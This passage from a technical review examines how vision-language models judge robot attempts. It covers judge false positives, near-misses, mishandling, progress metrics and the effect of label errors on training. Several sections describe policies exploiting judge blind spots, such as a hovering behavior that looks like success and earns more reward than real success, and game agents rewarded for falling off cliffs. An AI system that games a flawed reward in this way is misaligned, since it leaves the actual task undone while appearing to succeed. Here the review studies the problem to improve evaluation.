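| Gemma-4-31B-it | 16% | 32% |
| 8B judge from Lee and colleagues | 19% | 63% |

Gemini 3 Flash does lean toward judging attempts as successes. Gemma leans toward failure, even though its reasoning first suggested the bias toward success. Gemma may still judge some doubtful cases as successes, as the examples show, but it can't be doing so in most of them unless its many false negatives have a separate cause.

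Whether a judge errs toward strictness or leniency also depends on the recordings. The judge from Lee and colleagues rejected most of the successes in the benchmark but passed all 30 staged household failures. Gemma correctly identified 22 of those 30 as failures.

RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B label nearly everything a failure, so almost all their errors are false negatives. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 produced a different kind of false negative when it scored the drawer that opened 2 out of 5. It seems to have failed to detect that the drawer opened, rather than applied a strict standard.

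None of these figures measures how often judges pass near-misses, which is probably more often than they pass failures in general. FailBench leaves out the middle grades, where many near-misses would fall. Its failures from RoboArena got only about a quarter or half of the way through the task, so a judge can reject them without noticing fine details.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Gemma wrote an average of 1,868 characters before its wrong answers and 1,464 before its right ones, and the median was also higher for wrong answers. This rules out the simple explanation that the model gets hard cases wrong because it reasons about them only briefly.

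In their summary, Navasardyan and colleagues go further and say that more reasoning effort doesn't reduce the bias. They never varied the effort, so they can't conclude this from their data. Hard recordings could easily cause both the longer reasoning and the errors.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 60% of the recordings are easy, and Gemma writes 1,250 characters about each and gets 10% of them wrong. On the other 40%, it writes 2,070 characters each and gets 45% wrong. Its wrong answers would then average about 1,865 characters and its right ones about 1,490, close to the actual figures, even if length had no effect on accuracy. The same pattern could appear even if longer reasoning helped on the hard recordings.

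The averages also combine both kinds of wrong answer. By the estimate above, most of Gemma's errors are successes it judged as failures, so the extra length may have little to do with a tendency to judge attempts successful.

A proper test would have the same model judge the same recordings with different limits on its reasoning. The closest result is in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), which used Qwen3-VL-8B to reward simulated robots on two tasks. Policies did worse when the judge explained each reward than when it gave only a 1 or a 0. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that longer text makes the task harder for the model. This is indirect evidence, because they compared the trained policies, not the judge's verdicts, and the judge was a small model that may reason poorly.

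### Possible causes

#### Training data full of successes

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them could learn that a robot reaching for something usually gets it. The clearest evidence comes from a related kind of model, a world model, which generates video of what would happen if a robot made given movements. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a world model to replay the recorded movements from 50 real clips, 20 of which showed a failed interaction with an object. After training on expert demonstrations, the world model showed 11 of the 20 failures as successes. Adding the robot policy's own attempts to the training data, including failed ones, reduced that number to one.

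That comparison measures the direction of the errors, which most others don't. But generating a video is a different task from judging one, and the second version also had more training data overall, so the failures may not explain all of the improvement.

The evidence for judges is less direct. Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge with and without the failures they had manufactured from successful demonstrations. Leaving those failures out raised its mean absolute error on the whole benchmark from 0.845 to 1.450. The error hardly changed on the RoboArena attempts, probably because both versions had trained on real failures from that source. Overly generous scores are the most likely reason for the increase, since every remaining demonstration in the training data had a score of 5, but mean absolute error doesn't distinguish scores that are too high from scores that are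 too low.

#### The instruction

An instruction such as "put the apple in the bowl" describes the successful outcome, so a model given it might be more likely to report that the apple is in the bowl. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. A model can also invent an outcome without such a hint, as Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did when it described the drawer and monkey videos.

The instruction could still make such inventions more common. To find out, researchers could show a judge the same failed attempt twice, once with the instruction and once with a neutral question about where the object ended up. Lee and colleagues did something similar, but they asked for a score with the instruction and a description without it, so the two outputs are hard to compare.

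The wording of one instruction that Gumbsch and colleagues used might have misled the judge. In a simulated task, the robot must move a can from a bin to one of four containers beside it. The standard instruction for the task begins "A can is placed in a bin", which describes the starting position but could be mistaken for the goal. The judge overrated the robot on this task, but nobody has tested whether that sentence was the reason.

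#### Taking the approach for the result

The half-turned bolt suggests that a judge may give credit for a movement that usually ends in success. The can task provides better evidence. Gumbsch and colleagues cut three successful demonstrations short at every time step, making one clip per step. A clip that ends before the can is in its container counts as a failure. Qwen3-VL-8B viewed five frames of each clip and passed about a quarter of the unfinished ones, including some that ended while the robot was only picking up the can.

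All the clips in this test come from demonstrations that eventually succeeded, so every false positive is a clip labeled a success too early. The result doesn't show why this happened. The model may have predicted that the robot would finish, or it may have misjudged where the can was. The test also includes no failed attempts, so it doesn't show how the model would judge a dropped can.

### Requiring more confidence

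A developer can make a judge stricter by accepting a success only when the model gives it a high probability. Guo and colleagues did this with Qwen3-VL-4B, which they had trained further on labeled attempts by their own robot. The judge receives 16 frames and a question about whether the robot completed the task. When they took its yes-or-no answers directly and compared them with their own labels on 40 attempts, they got these results:

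| | Judge answered success | Judge answered failure |
|---|---|---|
| 22 successes | 15 | 7 |
| 18 failures | 8 | 10 |

The judge accepted 23 attempts, of which 8 (35%) were failures. Its balanced accuracy was 0.62. The sample included only 18 failures, so the true share of failures that this judge accepts could be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds.

Guo and colleagues then accepted an attempt only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8, and they report a substantial drop in false positives on the same 40 attempts. If the direct answer amounts to a threshold of about 0.5, every attempt that passes at 0.8 would also have passed before. The stricter threshold can therefore reject more successes, but it cannot recover any of the 7 successes that the judge had already rejected.

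Suppose the stricter rule rejects 6 of the 8 false positives and 5 of the 15 successes the judge had correctly accepted. The share of failures among accepted attempts falls from 35% to 17%, but the judge now rejects 12 of the 22 successes.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how the verdicts are used. Guo and colleagues use them to filter training data, and their world model generates 500 attempts for each type of task, so they can discard many good ones and still have enough. The same judge would be a poor choice for deciding when a robot should retry, since the robot would keep redoing tasks it had already finished. It could also distort a ranking of policies if it rejected one policy's successes more often than another's.

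A threshold on the probability of "yes" filters out false successes only to the extent that the model assigns them lower probabilities than real ones. It might catch the error about the toy at the drawer if the model's uncertainty lowers that probability. It would probably miss the error about the apple, which the model described as clearly visible.

### Rewriting the instruction

Gumbsch and colleagues reduce false positives by changing the instruction instead of the threshold. Their method, Demo2Reward, needs only a few successful demonstrations, which are cut into clips as in the can task. A person or the simulator supplies the correct label for each moment.

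1. The judge labels all the clips using the current instruction.
2. A second VLM receives a labeled demonstration, the judge's error rates and five examples of its mistakes, and writes a new instruction.
3. The judge labels the clips again. The new instruction replaces the old one only if it gets a higher score.

The process repeats 100 times, and the score is:

score = share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted

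The small weight makes the penalty for false positives relatively large. Rejecting every success lowers the score by only 0.01, the same as passing one more failure in a hundred. An instruction that makes the judge answer "failure" to everything therefore scores 1.00, compared with 1.01 for a perfect one. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the process rarely improves on such an instruction once it reaches one, so they run it ten times from different starting points and keep the best result.

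The table shows the judge's results before and after tuning on four simulated tasks. The two nut tasks come from different simulators.

| Task | Failures passed | Successes accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can into container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% | 0.87 → 0.84 |
| Square nut onto peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% | 0.66 → 0.53 |
| Round nut onto peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% | 0.48 → 0.57 |
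| Pulling a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% | 0.50 → 0.71 |

Before tuning, the judge was too lenient only on the can task. On the other three tasks, the same model, given a similarly generic instruction, rejected most or all of the successes. Success-heavy training data can't explain this difference by itself, because the model's training was the same for all four tasks.

Tuning removed every false positive, but balanced accuracy fell on two of the tasks. For the square nut, the tuned judge accepted only about one in fifteen successes. The loss on the can task may be less serious than it looks, because the new instruction requires the arm to be still and clear of the can. The judge may therefore reject a clip that ends just after the placement but accept one that ends a moment later. During training, it judges each attempt only once, at the end.

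The zeros in the table are also weaker evidence than they look, because Gumbsch and colleagues chose each instruction based on its performance on the same clips. Policies trained with the tuned judge generally did better than those trained with the original one, including on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, which is stronger evidence that the method works.

Most of the tuned instructions tell the judge to answer 1 only under listed conditions and 0 otherwise, which reverses the rule Gemma seemed to follow. Some of the conditions have little to do with the task. One instruction calls a blue stick red, apparently because it looks that way to the model. Another, for closing a box with its lid, requires the gripper to lift the box off the table and doesn't mention the lid.

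Such conditions can work as long as new attempts resemble the demonstrations. The tuning process can't discover mistakes that the demonstrations don't contain, although a developer could add examples of failed attempts to the prompt. The original instruction for the can requires the robot to put it in its corresponding container, but the tuned instruction accepts any compartment, so a judge that followed it exactly would pass a can in the wrong one.

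## Tasks completed with the object handled wrongly

A robot can put a cup exactly where it was told to and still knock over a bowl, spill nuts or drag the cup across the table on the way. The last frame will still show a toppled bowl, spilled nuts or a cup balanced on the edge of a shelf. But a collision that leaves the bowl standing, or a drop followed by a second grasp, may leave no trace, in which case a judge that looks only at the final state can't detect it.

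Even visible evidence of mishandling may not lower the score if the judge is asked about something else. If the task is only to move the cup, a judge can correctly follow Lee and colleagues' five-point scale and still give a 5 to an attempt that toppled the bowl. Judges that score progress frame by frame have a similar weakness, because their scores keep rising as the cup gets closer to its target, whether or not the bowl is standing.

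### Three reward models and human rankings

Tian and colleagues compared three reward models with human rankings of real attempts at 723 tasks from RoboArena, with two to six attempts per task. The person who ran each test scored every attempt from 0 to 100, compared two attempts directly, and wrote down why one was better. The reasons included a stable grasp, a good placement and unsafe contact.

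- ReWiND is a network that Tian and colleagues trained on the Open X-Embodiment demonstrations. As in *TaRL*, the target scores rise steadily with time in successes and stay at 0 in failures, but here altered copies of the demonstrations stand in for the failures.
- GVL, the method that scores shuffled frames, here uses GPT-5 as its VLM.
- Robo-Dopamine is a VLM with further training in scoring progress. It receives three camera views and a picture of the goal, taken from a successful attempt.

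For each attempt, they added up the scores of all the frames. They then took every pair of attempts at the same task with different human scores, and counted how often the model ranked the two in the same order as the person:

agreement = pairs in the same order / all pairs with different human scores

Guessing would give an agreement of 0.50. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.77 for picking and placing (427 tasks). The other task types, in order of increasing complexity, were pushing and pulling (32), opening and closing (72), stacking (47), reorienting objects (68), pouring (30) and tool use (47). Agreement fell to the low or middle 0.60s for reorienting and pouring, and to between 0.52 and 0.62 for tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard.

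These figures are weaker evidence about mishandling than they seem, because most RoboArena attempts fail outright. *Event2Reward* (2026) sorts 8,146 of them by outcome and counts 7,348 failures, 370 normal successes and 428 suboptimal ones. More than half of the successes were flawed in some way, but only about a tenth of the attempts succeeded. Most of the pairs probably include at least one failure. A model could rank those pairs badly because it misjudged how far a failed attempt got, even if it noticed every spill and collision.

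Adding up the frame scores also favors long attempts. Suppose a clean attempt lasts 20 frames and its score climbs evenly from 0 to 100, for a total of about 1,000. A failed attempt that lasts 40 frames and whose score climbs evenly to only 60 would total about 1,200. Tian and colleagues describe no correction for length, so this could explain some of the disagreement. The tool-use result is also imprecise. If the 47 tasks supplied 100 pairs, a figure near 0.57 would have a margin of error of about 0.10.

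### The lid that hit the bowl

In the clearest example of mishandling, a lid hit a bowl, although the instruction ruled that out. Tian and colleagues recorded it on their own two-armed robot, so it isn't part of the RoboArena results. All three models kept raising their scores as the lid moved toward the table, even during the frames showing the failure.

The three models work differently and may have gone wrong for different reasons.

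ReWiND learned its scores from elapsed time. In a successful demonstration, the lid is close to the table in late frames, so the model learns to score such frames highly. Its artificial failures are recordings of successes that have been shuffled or otherwise altered, which doesn't produce realistic collisions.

Robo-Dopamine compares an earlier state with a later one and estimates how much closer the robot has come to the goal. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its output as a step between −1 and 1, so a negative value can indicate a setback. But if a robot displaces a bowl while moving a lid to the table, the lid still gets closer to the table, and the displaced bowl lowers the score only if the model treats the bowl as part of the task.

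GPT-5 should have had the best chance of catching the collision, because its prompt included instructions to give low scores when the robot approached undesired actions and allowed a 0 for a clear safety violation. But the prompt also presented the frames in random order, with an instruction to evaluate each one independently. In a single frame, a lid hitting a bowl can look the same as a lid passing close in front of it, so shuffling the frames makes it harder to notice an event that unfolds over several of them.

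Even if GPT-5 had scored the collision frames correctly, the total would hardly have changed. Suppose the score climbs from 0 to 100 over 30 frames, for a total of about 1,500. If the model gave 0 instead of about 60 to each of the two frames that show the collision, the total would fall by 120, or 8%, to about 1,380. A clean attempt three frames shorter would total about 1,350 and still rank below the attempt with the collision.

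### Value-order correlation

Researchers usually test progress scores with value-order correlation (VOC), which measures how closely a model's scores follow the order of the frames in time. For n frames with no tied scores, it is:

VOC = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a frame's position in time and its position when the frames are ranked by score. Suppose a recording has five frames and the robot knocks something over after the third. A judge that ignores the accident and scores the frames 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 has a VOC of 1, the maximum. A judge that lowers its score after the accident and gives 10, 40, 60, 20 and 30 has a VOC of 0.2.

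*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) warns that VOC can penalize correct decreases in this way. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) computes VOC only on clean successes, excluding failures and recoveries. This avoids the problem but leaves no mishandling in the test for the judge to detect.

Liang, Lin and colleagues measured how misleading VOC can be. They labeled how much of the task was complete at each moment in 1,117 videos of real robots, then checked whether judges lowered their scores when the robot lost progress. For comparison, they included a clock that scores each frame by elapsed time alone. The three commercial models in the table are from 2026 and received each video as frames in order, one per second. The VOC figures use a version of the formula based on scores instead of ranks.

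| Judge | VOC | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0% | none reported |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 24% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 24% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.891 | 20% | 69% |
| ROBOMETER | 0.832 | 26% | 18% |
| 4B judge from Lee and colleagues | 0.807 | 4% | 21% |

The clock had the best VOC but detected no setbacks. When the commercial models compared two neighboring frames at a time, they detected more of the setbacks (33 to 38%), but only 26 to 33% of the setbacks they reported were real.

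Half of the setbacks in the test mark the end of a failed attempt, which may be hard to time to the second. Another four in ten follow a drop or a failed release, which should be easier to notice, but the seven commercial models tested with whole videos detected only 12 to 39% of these setbacks.

In one video, a robot putting books back knocks over the shelf and undoes all its progress. Liang, Lin and colleagues plot the scores of nine judges. Five of the scores fell almost to zero, but those from PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut, two VLMs trained to judge robots, ended higher than before the accident. Both models have a much higher VOC than the smallest version of Robo-Dopamine, which did lower its score.

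Some judges do react to accidents. In the paper that introduced ROBOMETER, Liang and colleagues show examples in which its progress score falls sharply after the robot drops or spills something. In the larger test, ROBOMETER also detected 55% of the setbacks in which a completed step came undone, although these setbacks occurred in only seven attempts.

The labels in this test depend on the state of the task. The toppled shelf affects the label because the books belong on it, but a bowl with no part in the task could fall over without changing the label. The test therefore doesn't cover mishandling that leaves progress intact, which is probably harder to detect. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that policies with similar progress scores over time can differ in contact, collisions and safety. Even a perfectly accurate progress score wouldn't show which of those policies was rougher.

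*RoboValue* (2026) offers a partial fix called Cycle-VOC. The judge watches a successful recording played forward and then backward, and its score should rise in the first half and fall in the second. A judge that only follows elapsed time would get 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, an average of 0. The test detects such judges, but it doesn't show whether a judge would notice a collision, because a clean recording contains none in either direction.

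### Failure examples in the prompt

Tian and colleagues tried to correct GVL by adding examples of bad behavior to its prompt, without retraining the model. They compared three versions:

1. Descriptions only. A language model condensed the evaluators' comments on each task into a list of common failures, such as grasping the right object but never releasing it.
2. Descriptions with frames from real failed attempts.
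3. Descriptions and frames, with a score for each frame of the failed attempt.

Descriptions alone hardly helped, and adding frames produced a gain of about 8%, but only on simple tasks. Adding example scores raised agreement with the human rankings by about 10% on pouring and tool use, the hardest types. When the robot dropped a wiper in one recording, GVL sharply lowered its score only if the prompt included example scores. Even if the 10% gain means ten percentage points, GVL would still put more than a quarter of the tool-use pairs in the wrong order.

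The scores on the example frames came from GVL, not a person. Tian and colleagues had GVL score the same two attempts ten times and kept a set of scores whose totals matched the evaluator's preference. They then used the scores for the worse attempt as the example. This procedure ensures that the worse attempt has the lower total, but not that its score falls at the moment of the mistake.

The reported gains may also be too high, because the examples come from the same tasks as the attempts GVL had to rank, and each task has only two to six attempts. Tian and colleagues removed the attempt that supplied Robo-Dopamine's goal picture from the test, but they describe no such step for the failure examples. If the example attempts stayed in the test, GVL was ranking some attempts already labeled as bad in its prompt. Tian and colleagues cite the gains as a reason to collect more recordings of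 failures, but testing on separate attempts would give a more reliable estimate of them.

### Did the judge miss the event or discount it?

The prompt experiment gives mixed evidence on whether GPT-5 missed the mistakes or detected them but gave them too little weight. If it had only underweighted them, a description of what to penalize should have helped. It hardly did, and Tian and colleagues conclude that VLMs have trouble connecting written criteria with what a robot physically does. But the prompt also told the model not to assume that the listed failures had occurred, which may have made it less likely to use the list. On the hardest tasks, the example frames helped only when they came with scores, which suggests that the weighting was wrong as well.

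An easy first check would be to read GPT-5's descriptions of the frames, which the prompt requested along with each score. Tian and colleagues report the scores but don't analyze the descriptions. If GPT-5 mentioned the lid touching the bowl in the collision frames, it detected the contact but discounted it. A missing mention would prove less, because the model might have detected the contact without describing it.

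A more direct test would use recordings with a collision and similar recordings without one. The frames would stay in order, and people would first confirm that the collision is visible in them. Researchers would then take three steps:

1. Ask the judge whether the lid touched the bowl, without asking for a score.
2. Ask for a score in the usual way.
3. State in the prompt whether there was a collision, and ask for a score again.

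If the usual score for a collision is too high, the other two answers narrow down the cause.

| Answer about the collision | Score after the prompt mentions it | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Falls | The judge missed the event |
| Right | Stays high | The judge gave the event too little weight |
| Right | Falls | The judge can detect the event but doesn't check for it when scoring |
| Wrong | Stays high | The judge missed the event and would have discounted it anyway |

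The recordings without a collision are a necessary control, because a judge that always reports a collision would otherwise appear to detect every one.

A scoring method can also make the cause of a wrong score easier to trace. *BOT-Scale* (2026) computes its score from a record of the robot's deviations. If a run with a collision scores too high, a reader can check the record to see whether the method missed the collision or gave it too little weight.

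### Datasets that grade execution

Success labels can't show whether a judge notices rough handling, so researchers have begun to grade the execution itself. In *Eval-Actions*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 attempts by real robots, some controlled remotely by humans and some run by policies. For over 6,000 of these attempts, ten experts watched each video and gave a grade from 1 to 10. They considered whether the task succeeded, how smooth and efficient the movement was, and whether there were visible collisions, drops or other unintended contact.

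The table shows how closely different scores match the order of the experts' grades, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Score | Rank correlation with expert grades |
|---|---|
| Success or failure alone | 0.53 |
| Formula for success, smoothness, collisions and time | 0.78 |
| Same formula, with weights fitted to expert rankings | 0.90 |
| One expert compared with the others | 0.91 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, without further training | 0.01 |
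| AutoEval-S, a 4B model trained on these grades | 0.81 |

The experts agreed closely without any touch or force data, so ordinary video seems to contain enough information for consistent grades. But they knew whether each attempt had succeeded, which made part of the task easier.

The untrained model's result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, because InternVL3.5-4B is small and judged success correctly only 56% of the time. The trained model's result is more informative. A success label alone reaches a correlation of only 0.53, so the model must have learned something about how the robot carried out the task. But it may not have learned to recognize collisions, because Liu and colleagues also gave it a summary of the robot's joint movements, which can reveal jerky motion without any video. The model was also 99% accurate at identifying whether a person or a policy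 had controlled the robot, and it might have used that as a shortcut if one group tended to get better grades. On unfamiliar tasks with unfamiliar robot arms, its correlation fell to 0.71.

*RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) tested six policies on eight two-armed tasks in a simulator, which can count contacts directly, and recorded collisions, slips, jerkiness and other measures. The policy with the highest success rate on a task scored best in only 34 of 104 comparisons on the other measures. If success were unrelated to those measures, that policy would have scored best in about 17, so success is related to good execution but is a poor substitute for measuring it.

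A high collision count may not mean that the object was handled wrongly. People who successfully turned a valve by remote control averaged 6.4 collisions with the surroundings per attempt, while people who lifted a tray averaged none. Some of the contacts with the valve were probably necessary to turn it. The averages for the policies also include failed attempts, so they don't show how many successes involved rough handling.

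Wang, Ung and colleagues' simulator records when an object slips from the gripper or the robot hits something. Those records could supply labels for a test in which VLM judges answer questions about the same events from the rendered video. Wang, Ung and colleagues didn't test VLM judges themselves.

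## What a robot learns from the wrong labels

A wrong verdict does harm only when something acts on it. In reinforcement learning, the usual way to train on rewards, the robot makes many attempts, the judge scores them, and a program adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behavior more common. One wrong score among hundreds has little effect. Many wrong scores do more damage if they favor one behavior over another, so a blind spot is worse than the same number of random errors.

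### When errors only slow learning down

Suppose a judge gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It passes a share f of the failures and rejects a share g of the successes, whatever the robot does. A policy that truly succeeds in a share p of its attempts then earns, on average:

average label = (1 − g) × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (1 − f − g) × p

If f + g is below 1, a policy that succeeds more often gets more reward on average, so training still favors better policies. At exactly 1, every policy gets the same average reward, and above 1, worse policies get more. Balanced accuracy equals 1 − (f + g)/2, so f + g is below 1 exactly when the judge does better than chance.

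The coefficient of p is the share of a real difference that appears in the labels. The table gives this share for one judge from FailBench, using the error rates estimated earlier, and for the judge that Gumbsch and colleagues tested on clips of simulated tasks.

| Judge and task | f | g | 1 − f − g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, all of FailBench | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, can into container | 0.26 | 0 | 0.74 |
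| Same, with tuned instruction | 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, round nut onto peg | 0.05 | 0.99 | −0.05 |

With Gemini's error rates, policies that succeed 60% and 50% of the time would appear to succeed 66% and 61% of the time. The better policy still ranks higher, but the gap is half as wide. The two can still be told apart, but this takes about four times as many attempts as with correct labels, which is a serious burden on a real robot.

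More attempts can't help on the round nut task, because the judge rewarded unfinished clips slightly more often than finished ones. A policy trained on these labels would have a small incentive to leave the task unfinished.

### When errors depend on the behavior

The formula assumes that f is the same for every behavior, but a blind spot makes it higher for some behaviors than for others. For example, suppose a judge recognizes 80% of successes when a robot tries to put a toy on a towel. Behavior A succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise drops the toy in plain view, so the judge passes only 10% of its failures. Behavior B succeeds 10% of the time and otherwise holds the toy above the towel in a way that looks like success, so the judge passes 90% of its failures.

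| | True success rate | Reward from successes | Reward from failures | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.52 |
| B | 10% | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.89 |

Training favors B, although A succeeds six times as often. This would happen even with a more accurate judge, as long as it passed more than 49% of the hovering attempts.

Even if the robot later discovered a way to succeed every time, B would still earn more. The judge recognizes only 80% of successes, so a perfect policy earns 0.80. If the judge recognized every success, the perfect policy would earn 1.00 and B would earn 0.91. False negatives therefore matter too, because they lower the reward for doing the task properly.

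A test of the judge before training could easily miss the problem. Suppose a developer tests it on 1,000 attempts by a policy that uses behavior A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time. About 425 of the attempts fail, and the judge passes about 79 of those, or 18%. Its balanced accuracy is 0.81, higher than any judge's average on FailBench. Training then makes B the policy's most common behavior, and on B attempts the same judge has a balanced accuracy of only 0.45.

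This outcome isn't inevitable. Training can reinforce hovering only if the robot sometimes hovers, and a policy that starts from good demonstrations might rarely do so. But a half-trained policy tends to produce near-misses.

### Filtering, ranking and retrying

When the verdicts filter training data, the important figure is the share of kept attempts that really succeeded:

share of successes among kept attempts = p × (1 − g) / (p × (1 − g) + (1 − p) × f)

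Suppose a policy succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and the judge passes 80% of successes and 30% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge keeps 80 of the 100 successes and 270 of the 900 failures, so only 23% of the kept attempts are successes. If the policy succeeded in 60% of its attempts, 80% of the attempts kept by the same judge would be successes.

A set with 23% successes is still better than one with 10%, and a developer could repeat the process by training a new policy on the kept attempts, collecting more and filtering again. Whether this works depends on which failures the judge passes. In the table, each new policy copies its training data exactly, so its success rate equals the share of successes in that data. The judge in the middle column passes 30% of failures at random. The judge in the last column passes 90% of hovering attempts, which make up a third of the original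 failures, and rejects all other failures. Both judges pass exactly 270 failures in the first round.

| Success rate | Random errors | Errors on hovering only |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 10% | 10% |
| After one round | 23% | 23% |
| After two rounds | 44% | 21% |
| After three rounds | 68% | 19% |

When the judge's errors are random, each round of filtering removes more of the failures. With the blind spot, the first round removes every failure except hovering, and after that the judge passes hovering attempts at a higher rate than real successes. A real policy doesn't copy its data this exactly, but the example shows why a developer can't predict from the false-positive rate alone whether filtering will work.

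Policy ranking has the same weakness as rewards. If A and B were two finished policies under test, the judge would wrongly rank B well above A, and more trials would only make that ranking look more certain.

When a judge's verdict decides whether a robot tries again, repetition helps only if the judge's errors are random. A judge that randomly rejects a fifth of successes would reject three in a row less than 1% of the time, so a robot that had finished its task would soon stop. But if the judge never recognizes an open drawer from the camera's angle, the robot will keep returning to a drawer it has already opened. A false positive ends the attempt immediately, leaving the task unfinished.

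### Preferences between near-misses and successes

Preference labels might seem safer, since the judge only has to pick the better of two images. Wang and colleagues turn the labels into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model. Rearranged, its formula gives the difference in reward between two images:

r₂ − r₁ = ln(P / (1 − P))

Here P is the share of labels that prefer the second image. Suppose the second image always shows a success and the first a near-miss, and a VLM compares 100 such pairs. Wang and colleagues' method discards the ties, so a reward model that fitted the remaining labels exactly would learn these differences:

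| Success better | Near-miss better | Tie | P after discarding ties | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 10 | 60 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | none | nothing learned from these pairs |
| 20 | 30 | 50 | 0.40 | −0.4 |

Discarding ties is sensible if the remaining labels are mostly right. In the second row, the success still earns clearly more even though the VLM couldn't decide on most pairs. Counting each tie as half a vote for each image would have shrunk the difference to 0.4.

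If every pair of a success and a near-miss is labeled a tie, the reward model gets no direct evidence about which is better. It learns from other comparisons that both beat obvious failures. Because successes and near-misses look alike, it will probably give them similar rewards, so the policy earns little extra for finishing the task. In the last row, the near-miss earns more than the success, so training pushes the policy away from finishing.

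Wang and colleagues checked the VLM's choices between pairs of images against the simulator's measure of progress on seven tasks. In general, the closer two images were in progress, the more often the VLM chose wrongly or had no preference. It still made more correct choices than wrong ones on every task, and that was enough for learning. Policies trained on its preferences matched or beat policies trained on correct preferences on every task except folding a cloth.

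On one task, sweeping a cube into a hole, the policy trained on the VLM's labels did better than the one trained on the simulator's. Wang and colleagues suspect the simulator's reward was at fault, because it gave credit for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

Preferences also avoided a problem with direct scores. When the VLM scored single images of a robot opening a drawer, most scores were zero, and the reward model probably learned to output zero for everything. A comparison can still show which of two failed attempts came closer to succeeding.

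These results are less reassuring about blind spots than they look. In the three tasks with a robot arm, the simulator made the arm transparent before the VLM received the images. A transparent gripper can't hide an object or appear to hold one, so the test removed the conditions that lead to several errors that matter on a real robot.

As a partial safeguard, the method also keeps sending images from the current policy to the VLM and retrains the reward model on the new labels. These labels can correct the reward model if it overrates a behavior the policy has discovered, but they will confirm the mistake if the VLM overrates that behavior too.

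### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

Results from Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that false positives often do more harm than false negatives. On the can task, they tuned the judge's instruction so that it made fewer false positives but more false negatives. By the formula for constant errors, the tuned judge preserves 0.69 of a real difference between policies, slightly less than the 0.74 before tuning, yet the policy trained with it did better.

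One reason is that successes are rare early in training. If 5 of 100 attempts succeed, the original judge would pass all 5 along with about 25 failures, so only one reward in six would go to a success. The tuned judge would pass three or four attempts, all of them successes.

This explanation fits the square nut task less well. The original judge made few false positives on that task, and tuning made it reject nearly all the successes. The tuned judge's labels should have been far less useful for training, yet the policy trained on them also did better. The judge's error rates on demonstration clips may not match those at the end of a full attempt.

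Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, examine the question directly, with a theory and experiments in video games. They treat the judge's reward as an estimate of how much true reward the agent can still earn from its current situation. The learned policy's shortfall compared with the best possible policy then has two parts:

shortfall = regret + bias

Regret is the part due to imperfect training on the rewards given, and bias is the part due to the rewards being wrong. The bias has an upper limit made of two terms: how far the estimates are too low in situations the best policy would reach, and how far they are too high in situations the learned policy reaches.

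If the estimates are cautious enough, the second term can't be positive, but a single false positive can break that guarantee. Huang and colleagues conclude that false positives raise the upper limit on the bias, while false negatives don't. The argument makes intuitive sense because an agent seeks out situations where its reward is too high. But estimates that are too low increase the first term, and a higher upper limit on the shortfall doesn't prove that the actual shortfall is larger. In the theorem, Huang and colleagues claim only that false positives can "potentially" slow learning.

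#### The game experiments

Huang and colleagues used three environments: the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the survival game Crafter, and Minigrid, where an agent follows instructions in a world of simple shapes. Models related to CLIP provided the rewards by measuring how similar the agent's behavior was to a written instruction. Because these models don't produce written verdicts and none of the environments involves a robot, the results apply only by analogy to models that judge robots.

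Recordings still received high similarity scores after Huang and colleagues reversed them, cut them short or paired them with a negated instruction. During training in Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

To compare the two kinds of error, they built artificial reward models from the true subgoals. One version removed a percentage of the rewards. The other kept them all and added false rewards, a tenth of the normal size, at a percentage of locations on the map. Agents did worse with the false rewards. But a percentage of the whole map probably covers many more places than the same percentage of a few subgoals, so the second version may simply have contained more errors.

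Their remedy, BiMI, makes rewards rarer in two ways. It pays once per instruction, and only if the similarity exceeds a threshold set with known successes. It then subtracts the frequency with which the model has recently reported that instruction as fulfilled:

reward = max(1 − frequency, 0) if the similarity reaches the threshold, and 0 otherwise

If the model labels 70% of moments "climbing the ladder", the reward for that label falls to 0.3. The table shows scores with one of the two reward models tested. DEIR rewards exploring unfamiliar situations and doesn't use a VLM.

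| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| VLM | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| VLM with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| VLM with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

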